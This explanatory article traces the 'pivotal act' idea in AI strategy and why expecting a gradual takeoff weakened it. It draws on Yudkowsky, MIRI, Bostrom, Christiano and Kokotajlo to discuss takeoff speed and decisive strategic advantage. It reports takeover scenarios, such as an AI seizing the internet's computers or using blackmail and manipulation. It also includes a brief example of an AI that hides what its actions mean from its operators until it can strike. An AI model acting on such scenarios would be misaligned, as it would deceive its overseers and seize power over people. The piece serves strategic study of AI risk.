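# Why support for pivotal acts declined once AI takeoff was expected to be gradual

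## What is a pivotal act, and what is a gradual takeoff?

A pivotal act is a deliberate action that changes humanity's course so much that unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) no longer threatens to destroy it. Most people who discuss the idea imagine a single project taking this action with the help of the first powerful AI that does what its operators intend. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The idea appealed to people who expected one project to suddenly get far ahead of all the others. It lost much of its appeal as more of them came to expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable over years, several projects have similar capabilities, and weaker systems change the world along the way.

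### The definition and its guard

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 for Arbital, a website of reference articles, many of them on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend). Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes even a cure for cancer or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, because either would leave the world just as exposed to a hostile AI as before. Yudkowsky's candidates are raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people clearly outthink the cleverest unenhanced ones, or building an AI with one limited task, such as preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

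Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can scan human brains and run them as software, which its operators use to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. This does not solve alignment, and the researchers might still fail. But they would get about 27 years of work done for each day that passes outside, instead of racing everyone else at equal speed. Yudkowsky counts this as a pivotal act because it greatly improves the odds of success, even though the outcome would still be undecided. He compares the situation to dealing cards until either a red ace (a good superintelligence) or a black ace (a fatal one) turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

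He also declared the term "guarded", which is a request to take unusual care not to stretch it. He was concerned that people who learn that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped will find a roundabout argument for its relevance. His example is a grant-seeker who would rather write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots than work on controlling something smarter than its makers. The grant-seeker argues that the paper bears on human survival because unemployment slows growth, slow growth worsens relations between countries, and worse relations make an AI arms race harder to prevent. But this argument depends on world economic growth, which is large and affected by countless other things, whereas the fifty uploaded researchers would be the only uploads in existence.

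Delay alone does not make an act pivotal either. If a saboteur wrecked the world's chip factories, their owners would rebuild them, and a decade later everyone would face the same danger. A delay of a few years is pivotal only if someone uses the time, for instance to solve alignment. Yudkowsky's best-known example, melting all the world's GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI), qualifies because it would block AI training until somebody chose to lift the block.

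A pivotal act has to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's *acute risk period* entry uses a broader definition that includes nuclear war. In this debate, an aligned AI is one that reliably does what its operators intend, at least for the task at hand. This standard falls well short of perfect values, and in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* Yudkowsky asks only for a system that will not kill literally everyone.

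The Arbital definition doesn't require a lone actor, force or secrecy. Yudkowsky even lists a unified world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. But Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, found that many people took the term to mean some dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Their reading was somewhat understandable, because several of Yudkowsky's examples put one powerful AI in the hands of one group of operators, and an AI able to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence could presumably do much more. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, the researcher Andrew Critch kept the idea of a large change but rejected the lone actor, and he called the shared alternative a pivotal process.

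### The 2022 dispute over the term

For years, the term "pivotal act" was little used outside MIRI's circle, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. By the post's account, the term spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up from context. The post criticizes people's use of the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter added that an act that buys six years is enough only if there is a further plan that secures the future provided humanity survives six years after AGI arrives.

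Another commenter wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act" altogether. The commenter argued that the term artificially divides the range of possible actions and encourages heroics, which mostly aren't what makes complex systems safe. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant by intervening throughout the design and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than by relying on one strong intervention. Firefighters might save the plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from these other measures. The commenter called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidier one that turns out to be harder, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

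A defender of the term thought these objections were far too general. He argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process gets humanity from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately does something large. A rule of thumb about complex systems doesn't help people recognize an exception, and he thought AGI was new enough to be one. He also thought that vague plans feel hopeful largely because nobody has worked out the details. The critic replied that incentives might do much to push developers toward aligned systems, since they may find that those systems perform better, but he did not claim that incentives would be enough.

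The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end any plan implies. A third participant, unsure about the whole frame, still found it useful because many helpful-sounding plans would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them together. The two sides still disagreed about whether many small changes could together be enough. The power plant example does not settle this, because engineers learned to build layered defences partly by studying accidents that the world survived. Whether AI developers will get the same chance depends a great deal on how abruptly AI improves.

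### Two senses of a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The older way of timing it measures how quickly the AI itself pulls ahead. Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, quotes the scale from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers often call a leap of a few months fast too. The scenario behind the scale was one AI, built by one project, improving itself until nobody could resist it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports hearing people attribute that scenario to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and dismiss it as very unrealistic.

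In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow, or gradual, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output serves as a proxy for AI capability. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive years before incredibly powerful AI, in which case the weaker systems should speed up growth before the stronger ones arrive.

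Two hypothetical paths illustrate the test. On both, human output starts at 100 in 2030 and grows 3 percent a year, and AI output is added to this. AI output triples every year on path A, while on path B it starts much smaller but grows tenfold every year.

| Year | World output, path A | World output, path B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 101 | 100 |
| 2031 | 107 | 103 |
| 2032 | 119 | 106 |
| 2033 | 147 | 111 |
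| 2034 | 225 | 127 |
| 2035 | 454 | 256 |

Path A passes because output more than doubles between 2030 and 2034, before it first doubles in a single year. Path B fails because output grows by just over a quarter in the four years before its one-year doubling, even though AI improves at a constant rate throughout. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* criticized the test because AI can develop steadily but barely affect the economy until it is close to transforming it. In his reply, Christiano put the dividing line at AI output roughly tripling each year, assuming AI can replace human work one for one.

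Even a gradual takeoff would be startling by historical standards, and a fast one would be nearly without precedent. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for any doubling that took less than a quarter as long as every doubling before it. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, though no earlier doubling had taken four thousand years or less. He probably found another in the six thousand years before that, around the beginning of farming. Records from these periods are thin. A fast AI takeoff would be a third case, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's probability of one as about one in three.

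Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the test would not be met. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it, he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that weaker systems would not noticeably change the growth figures, because technology is often not what holds the economy back. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators cause nearly all the delay.

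Takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's test and fast in the other sense. Output could double over four years, which would pass the test, and one system could still pull ahead of all the others in the following week. The notes titled *Soft-hard takeoff* suggest treating the shape of progress before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff, and raise the possibility that Christiano and MIRI don't disagree about the speed at all.

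"Gradual" is a less misleading word than "slow" for Christiano's view. If weaker systems transform the world first, large changes come sooner than they would if everything waited for one breakthrough. The title of a 2024 LessWrong post by the user Raemon calls "slow" takeoff "a terrible term" for a takeoff that may be even faster.

### Speed, spread and warning

Whether one project could carry out a pivotal act depends on how far ahead it is. Its lead time is how long the second project needs to reach what the first can do today. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to prevail over the rest of the world combined, or to "take over the world", as Kokotajlo puts it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. A small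 group would need a very large lead. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

People arguing about takeoff can easily conflate how fast AI improves, how evenly capability is spread across projects, and how much warning the world gets. Christiano conflates speed and spread in his opening, where he contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous and distributed acceleration.

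A faster takeoff turns the same lead time into a larger advantage. With a six-month lead, the leader's AI output would be about 1.7 times the runner-up's on path A and about 3.2 times on path B. But speed does not create the lead. Three projects a week apart could go through a very fast takeoff at nearly the same time, and a single company or state programme could be the only one to go through a very gradual takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the number of serious competitors depends partly on when takeoff happens: a slow, continuous takeoff probably brings in more actors, but if it comes soon, the leaders are more likely to be today's top companies, which are mostly Western and may find it easier to coordinate on safety.

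How much warning people get depends on who they are and what they watch. On path B, anyone inside the industry would notice AI output growing tenfold a year, but economic growth statistics would look ordinary until 2033, so a government that watched only the economy would have about a year to react. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a similar case, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. Capabilities may then rise very quickly through software improvements, with a greater risk that one laboratory or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, while the world otherwise looks much as it does now. A gradual takeoff gives people time to respond to a warning, but they might not use it. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators carried on at their usual pace.

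Expecting gradual change made one decisive act by one project look less possible and less needed. A project can impose its will on everyone else only if no rival is close enough to stop it, which depends mostly on how widely AI capabilities are spread. The need for such an act depends more on how fast AI advances and how much warning people get. If weaker AI arrives years before the dangerous kind and people use that time well, there may be less left for a single act to do.

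## Why did early strategists think the first aligned AI would have to act alone?

Most early AI strategists expected one system to pull far ahead quickly, with little warning for anyone outside the project. This expectation goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding more improvements, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarized it as machines "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". If that happens inside one project, the future depends on what that project has built, and nobody else has time to take part in the decision.

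### Everyone, a majority, or one group

Yudkowsky (2008) turned this expectation into a strategy in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to do a particular job.

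Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people keep proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to work, but he warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. He usually preferred local strategies, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics.

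Which strategy could work for AI depended on what powerful AIs can do to humanity and to one another. Yudkowsky thought people have no more say in this than in the speed of light. His term for an AI that stably avoids harming people was "Friendly AI", and his chapter covers four possibilities:

| What AI turns out to be like | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a hostile minority | A majority |
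| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and even one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | One group, with a fairly easy job |
| The first AI past some threshold can exterminate humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly | One group, with an extremely hard job |
| A single hostile AI can exterminate humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI is able to stop people from building more | Everyone |

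Eliezer Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed if its survival required everyone to cooperate, because someone would eventually refuse, just as someone who keeps dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs. His later Arbital article uses a version of the same image, with red and black aces. He planned instead for a case in which one group has an extremely hard job, and called this a first-mover effect. The group would have to get Friendly AI right only once, in one place, but on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

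The first mover's lead could be tiny. Yudkowsky imagines one AI working out how proteins fold three days before its rival does, and then inventing molecular nanotechnology six hours before the rival. The leading AI can then rearrange matter fast enough to shut down its rival's research before that research succeeds. In another of his examples, the first AI to take over the internet's computers denies them to every later AI, and then stops other projects by economic domination, blackmail or manipulation. Only one example, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, needs AI projects to be so sparse that no other system reaches the same stage in time.

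Yudkowsky argued that a well-behaved AI would make no difference to the outcome if it could neither defeat unrestricted AIs nor prevent people from building them. He raised this objection to the proposal to build AIs that choose not to grow beyond a fixed level of ability. He was also unwilling to rely on regulation to keep dangerous AI from ever appearing. Governments can try to control uranium, but computers are everywhere, and laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. Better hardware also reduces how much a developer has to understand to build an AI, without making a Friendly one any easier to build, so more and more people would become able to make the fatal mistake.

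In the 2008 view, the AI itself acts alone. Its makers' job is to give it the right motives, and it then protects humanity by whatever means it finds. This differs greatly from the later idea of a pivotal act, in which operators use a powerful AI as a tool for one task and then switch it off.

### How sure was Yudkowsky about speed?

People still disagree about how fast the chapter expects takeoff to be. One reader in 2026 described it as openly undecided about the speed, though very concerned with the fastest plausible cases. A LessWrong commenter noted that Yudkowsky gives a rapid increase a "dominant" probability. The commenter is right about what Yudkowsky believed. He wrote that sharp jumps in intelligence were possible, likely, and more probable than the alternative. But he also refused to give a narrow range and wanted a strategy that would do no harm if the jump never came, so the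 2026 reader's description fits his plan better than his forecast.

His main argument for a jump is an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. At *k* = 1.0006 it doubled in strength every two minutes. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2. The doubling took this long only because a few of the neutrons come out late. Without them it would have taken about a tenth of a second.

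Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to an AI that rewrites itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 (1 divided by 0.0006) before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the chain on average never stops growing. A team could therefore make steady progress for years, see nothing unusual, and then push the average above one.

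This example shows that slow construction can end in a sudden rise, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Uranium atoms don't get harder to split over a short reaction, but improvements to a mind might get harder to find, and then *k* would fall again as the AI got better. Yudkowsky later treated the returns from using an AI's improved abilities to improve it further as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

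The chapter also gives a reason to assume a jump even if one isn't likely. Fast-growing AIs are harder to control, and an AI designed to stay Friendly under the worst conditions should also stay Friendly under easier ones, just as a bridge that can support trucks can also support cars. The reverse is not true. Yudkowsky expected that if no jump came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and would have lost nothing by preparing for one.

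The bridge comparison works better for engineering than for politics. Research on making an AI safe probably carries over from a fast takeoff to a slow one. But Yudkowsky himself says that majoritarian strategies take decades of movement-building. If people spend those decades preparing for one group to succeed alone and then discover that they need a majority, they can't recover the lost time.

### Bostrom's front-runner

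In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a similar argument about competing projects. Whether one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. In past races for important military technologies, the runner-up was usually months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the first American flew in space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin.

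Suppose the leading project begins takeoff six months before the runner-up. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the runner-up starts, even though the two looked like close competitors a month before takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the leader is only a twentieth of the way through when the runner-up starts, and other projects probably join them. Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff would very likely leave one project in front, a slow one would probably leave several, and one lasting months or a few years could have either result.

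A project with a decisive strategic advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as nobody outside it can successfully oppose it. *The Polarity Problem*, a later draft paper on the same question, calls a future shaped by one superintelligence "unipolar" and a future shaped by several "multipolar".

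The United States did not take over the world during its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, but Bostrom argued that the reasons human governments hold back might not restrain an AI. Governments can't be sure how large their advantage is, they fear heavy losses, their members disagree, and many follow rules about what they may do to others. A superintelligent AI with ambitious goals would have fewer of these reasons to hold back and a much larger advantage. The argument applies best to an AI that acts for itself, because a group of people controlling an AI would still have doubts and disagreements. Bostrom was describing what a front-runner could do, not recommending it, and elsewhere in the book he favours collaboration between projects.

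Years before Christiano's 2018 essay, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that a lone front-runner would gain a wide lead. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. In the 2011 debate, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't make much of this, since he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

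### MIRI's 2017 strategy

MIRI (2016) described a fairly cooperative way things might go well. In the short term, a research community would come to understand the problems and produce formal tools for them, and AI researchers would move toward a minimal consensus on best practices. The strategy that MIRI (2017) published with its next fundraiser was much more specific about the final stages. MIRI started from a good outcome and worked backward, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until it reached something people could do now.

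People want a good long-run future for all sentient beings. But nobody can yet say with confidence what that would be, and anyone who rushes to lock in an answer will probably make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out, which can't begin until the acute risk period ends. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require some new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it in time was to have an AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should be aligned and have "the bare minimum of capabilities" needed for those tasks.

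The project that built the first aligned AI would need a strong understanding of what each part of its system was doing and why, which required leading researchers to steer early toward kinds of AI that people can understand. It would also need a technological edge and what MIRI called operational adequacy, which included keeping its research secret, having enough resources, putting alignment first and being committed to the common good. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

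MIRI also asked for "trustworthy command". In the comments under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up post, MIRI explained that everyone in charge should understand how dangerous and difficult alignment is. Non-technical leaders should be unable to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. On the common good, MIRI wanted moral humility, so that the project would not rush to carry out every idea that sounded good to its members. These safeguards against recklessness all operate inside the project and give outsiders no way to overrule it.

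Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. The follow-up post corrected them: the list described "what we'd be least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. MIRI's own part was research on the kinds of AI that people could align, and it saw other, less likely paths to a good outcome that also deserved some of the world's resources. (It has since turned to campaigning for a halt to AI development.)

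The strategy depends less on a fast takeoff than the 2008 argument does, because none of its steps requires AI to improve suddenly. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, a lead lets the front-runner overpower everyone else, whereas MIRI wanted the project to have enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. The project did not have to be small or private. MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. A coalition of governments with one shared laboratory would have fitted the strategy, so "alone" here means one project, not necessarily one company or country.

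### Why a limited task?

Yudkowsky's 2008 plan called for what he and others at MIRI later named a Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement to bring about a good future. By 2017, MIRI preferred to have an AI do one limited task. The simplest reason is that the makers of a Sovereign have to get its values right. If they omit or misunderstand something that matters, the AI may shape the whole future without it. The makers of a limited AI can leave most questions about what is good open, because the AI's only job is to give people time to answer them.

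A limited task also needs fewer abilities. The follow-up post argues that every additional capability developers have to align adds some difficulty and new ways to fail. An AI that designs one kind of machine, for instance, may not need to model human psychology in detail, and an AI that doesn't model people well is worse at manipulating them. Fewer abilities also make it more realistic for developers to account for all the advanced computation in their system, as MIRI asked them to. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unexpected weaknesses.

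MIRI wanted developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" to over-engineer it for safety and also keep its abilities to a minimum. At least two readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with. MIRI did not regard weakness as a form of safety. A commenter asked whether developers could take a system with a known flaw that would show up only at a higher level of intelligence and simply run it well below that level. The reply was that anyone who has to rely heavily on this with their first AGI is probably in a really bad position. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its developers intended. A system that never searches for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved is more promising than one that does search for them and fails only because, say,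 it doesn't have enough hardware.

These are good reasons to prefer a limited AI to a Sovereign, but they don't show that a limited AI is easy to align. Its task still has to end the acute risk period by preventing everyone else from building a fatal AI, and even the simplest task that would work might be very demanding. MIRI also left a good deal unexplained. When another commenter asked whether it would publish more about the strategy, MIRI answered that some of the topics were sensitive and that it had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it was comfortable publishing. The commenter replied that MIRI had apparently moved from one step (build a Sovereign) to two (build a limited AI first), and perhaps to three, without explaining why.

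### The classic argument in five premises

None of these authors set out the argument in exactly this form, but their reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Takeoff is fast. (This is the claim about speed.)
2. One project leads by a wide margin. (This depends partly on speed.)
3. Other projects soon reach the same capabilities. (This does not depend on speed.)
4. Some of those projects will be careless. (This does not depend on speed.)
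5. Nobody else will stop them. (This depends partly on speed.)

Therefore the leader must stop them.

Premise 2 depends only partly on speed because, as the previous section explained, a faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable but doesn't create it. Money and secrecy also matter. Premise 5 depends on speed because governments need time to notice a danger and agree on what to do, though time may not be enough if they don't believe in the danger or don't trust one another.

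Premise 3 depends on hardware getting cheaper and ideas spreading, both of which happen whether takeoff is fast or gradual. Premise 4 depends mostly on the number of projects. If each project independently has a 10 percent chance of being fatally careless, the chance that at least one is fatally careless is 65 percent with ten projects and 88 percent with twenty. A gradual takeoff may reduce this risk a little by letting people learn from smaller accidents, but it may also increase the number of projects.

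A fast takeoff (premise 1) makes it plausible that premises 2 and 3 are both true, with the leader far ahead and the others about to catch up, because a lead can then be large in capability but short in time. Suppose that a project needs a hundred times its nearest rival's AI output before it can act alone. If AI output doubles every week, a lead of less than seven weeks is enough. The leader can then overpower its rivals, but it has to hurry because they will reach its current level within seven weeks. If AI output triples every year, as on the path from the previous section, the same advantage takes a lead of more than four years. A project with a lead like that has much less reason to hurry, and a project without one can't act alone.

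The conclusion also requires two conditions that are not on the list. The leader must have an AI it can trust with the task, and some task within that AI's abilities must actually end the danger. Even if only the leader can act, that doesn't by itself give it the right to, and none of the five premises addresses rights. Objections to acting alone on this ground are just as strong in a fast takeoff as in a gradual one.

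If takeoff is gradual, premise 1 is false, premises 2 and 5 are harder to defend, and premises 3 and 4 are about as plausible as before. Careless projects would still be a danger, as Yudkowsky insisted when he restated the argument in 2022, but there might no longer be a leader able to deal with them.

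## Would a gradual takeoff leave any project able to act alone?

A gradual takeoff would probably leave a private company unable to overpower everyone else, though a major state might still be able to. The argument against a single project being able to act alone comes mainly from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the essay revisited some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change and added new ones.

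### The world the leader would face

Christiano expected weaker AI systems to come first, and these matter for war as well as for growth. He thought an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would give its owners almost as much military power. So by the time a project has an AI that could have overpowered the world of 2018, its rivals have strong AI too, as do armies, governments and ordinary firms.

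Christiano expected investors to fund AI that could transform the world before anyone could build AI able to take it over. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the owner would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. He thought military rivals had a similar incentive. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky later argued over, a rival spends less money earlier, gains a large military advantage and uses it to "take your stuff".

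The same reasoning applies to an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky expected one prototype to cross a threshold and become far more capable than every other system. Christiano answered that if this prototype could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first.

Christiano also thought that sudden leaps happen mostly in fields where nobody has spent much money. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go much better than earlier programs, which he attributed to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led until then. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time AI could transform the economy, so the easy improvements would be gone. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the world went from spending $100 billion on AI research in its whole history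 to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Christiano roughly estimated that AI systems were becoming about twice as productive every year. When AI first matches people at AI research, it contributes about as much as the human researchers do, so progress speeds up but doesn't become instantaneous. The next doubling would still take something like six months to a year. A single overlooked idea could in principle put one group far ahead, but Christiano considered an idea worth a tenfold increase in computing power "a really exceptional find", and such ideas get rarer as a field matures. At one doubling a year, that idea would equal a little over three years of ordinary progress.

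Filan asked whether this meant that plenty of other people would have AI only moderately worse than the leader's. Christiano basically agreed, but added that it depends on what counts as one group. Training large systems has economies of scale, which may leave only a few very large firms. He imagined a $500 billion project at Google, which would make up a significant share of the economy and which its government would treat as a key strategic asset. His argument is therefore compatible with a highly concentrated industry, but it rules out a leader that nobody has noticed.

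Yudkowsky did not accept that similar technology would have similar effects. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery in a human brain but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world, and that no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because evolution produced humans through a fairly small change to an ape, which shows that small changes can have huge effects. His example does show that a leap is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers who are searching hard for useful systems would find nothing of great value just before the leap.

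Yudkowsky's point about alignment weakens the capacity argument more. The rival Christiano describes, which spends less and acts earlier, needs an AI that it can safely use at close to full strength, and Yudkowsky thought this unlikely. He expected sensible operators to keep a powerful AI hidden if using it would attract attention without saving the world. Slightly weaker systems might then exist without being widespread, because their owners don't dare to use them. But the leader has the same problem. If nobody can safely use their best AI, a lead in raw capability may not give a project any extra power to act.

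### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate, and the second is always four months behind. The leader's advantage is then

2^(lead time / doubling time),

where the doubling time is how long capability takes to double. The last column of the table gives the lead needed for the hundredfold advantage in the previous section's example.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a four-month lead | Lead needed for a hundredfold advantage |
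|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 times | 6.6 years |
| Four months | 2 times | 2.2 years |
| Month | 16 times | 6.6 months |
| Week | Over 100,000 times | 6.6 weeks |

At the yearly rate that Christiano described to Filan, a project with a four-month lead is about a quarter ahead of its follower. At the weekly rate, which is closer to the scenarios that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the same lead makes the follower irrelevant.

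Christiano, however, expected progress to speed up. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he talked about doubling times that fall from twelve months to six and then three. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the leader stays four months ahead. The leader is then 1.26 times as capable as the follower at the end of the first doubling, about 2.2 times at the end of the third, and about 11 times at the end of the sixth, just under two years after the start. Progress would presumably hit some limit before long, but a takeoff that begins gradually could still open a wide gap near its end if the follower stays four months behind.

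The formula also assumes that nothing leaks and that there is only one follower. Suppose there are five, each four months behind, who can pool their capabilities. If capability doubles every year, the five together have about four times the leader's capability, but if it doubles every month, the leader has about three times their combined capability. Comparing the leader only with the runner-up therefore overstates how close the leader is to a decisive strategic advantage.

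The most doubtful assumption is that a ratio of capabilities is a good measure of power. Christiano pointed out to Filan that having twice as many AI workers doesn't double what the world produces, because other things limit production. War has bottlenecks too. An AI that plans twice as well still has to work with the factories, weapons and soldiers available, and the other side may have nuclear weapons. But a small improvement may sometimes be decisive. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants to act against its operators waits while it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean, and strikes once it can hide everything. A project might similarly improve a weapon that nearly gets past its rivals' defences into one that does.

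### Kokotajlo's case for a lone winner

Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual picture, which he had heard Christiano describe as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still argued that there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would end up able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't expect a human group to use that ability to take over the world. A project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, which is very close to what supporters of a pivotal act have in mind.

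Kokotajlo concluded from military history that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated much larger empires in the colonial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a decade or so later those ships were obsolete too. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 equivalent to 400 Elo points, which in chess means winning about 90 percent of the time. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

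Kokotajlo acknowledged that these are rough guesses and that he is not a historian. The comparison is also between whole countries. Germany in 1939 had tens of millions of people, and its army and industrial economy were 29 years ahead of those of 1910. An AI company 30 years ahead in one technology still has to get its factories and security from the society around it.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could get far ahead of everyone else combined without innovating faster than the rest of the world. In his model, each project produces new ideas and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and the runner-up has 60. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,060, even though the leader has produced only a small fraction of the total. The leader also makes new discoveries slightly faster, so the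 gap grows. If having more ideas makes it easier to find further ones, the gap grows faster still.

To act alone, a project would have to keep its research secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the speed of research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. He also thought a project could go several years without sales, since DeepMind was then losing around a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, after receiving enormous investments or after governments nationalize them. One of them starts with a one-year lead, which spying, leaks and sales might cut to six months. By then, six months could bring as much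 progress as decades did during the Industrial Revolution.

According to Kokotajlo, Britain passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its new machines from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. He thought an AI project would keep its secrets better because a single laboratory has far fewer places to leak from than an entire economy.

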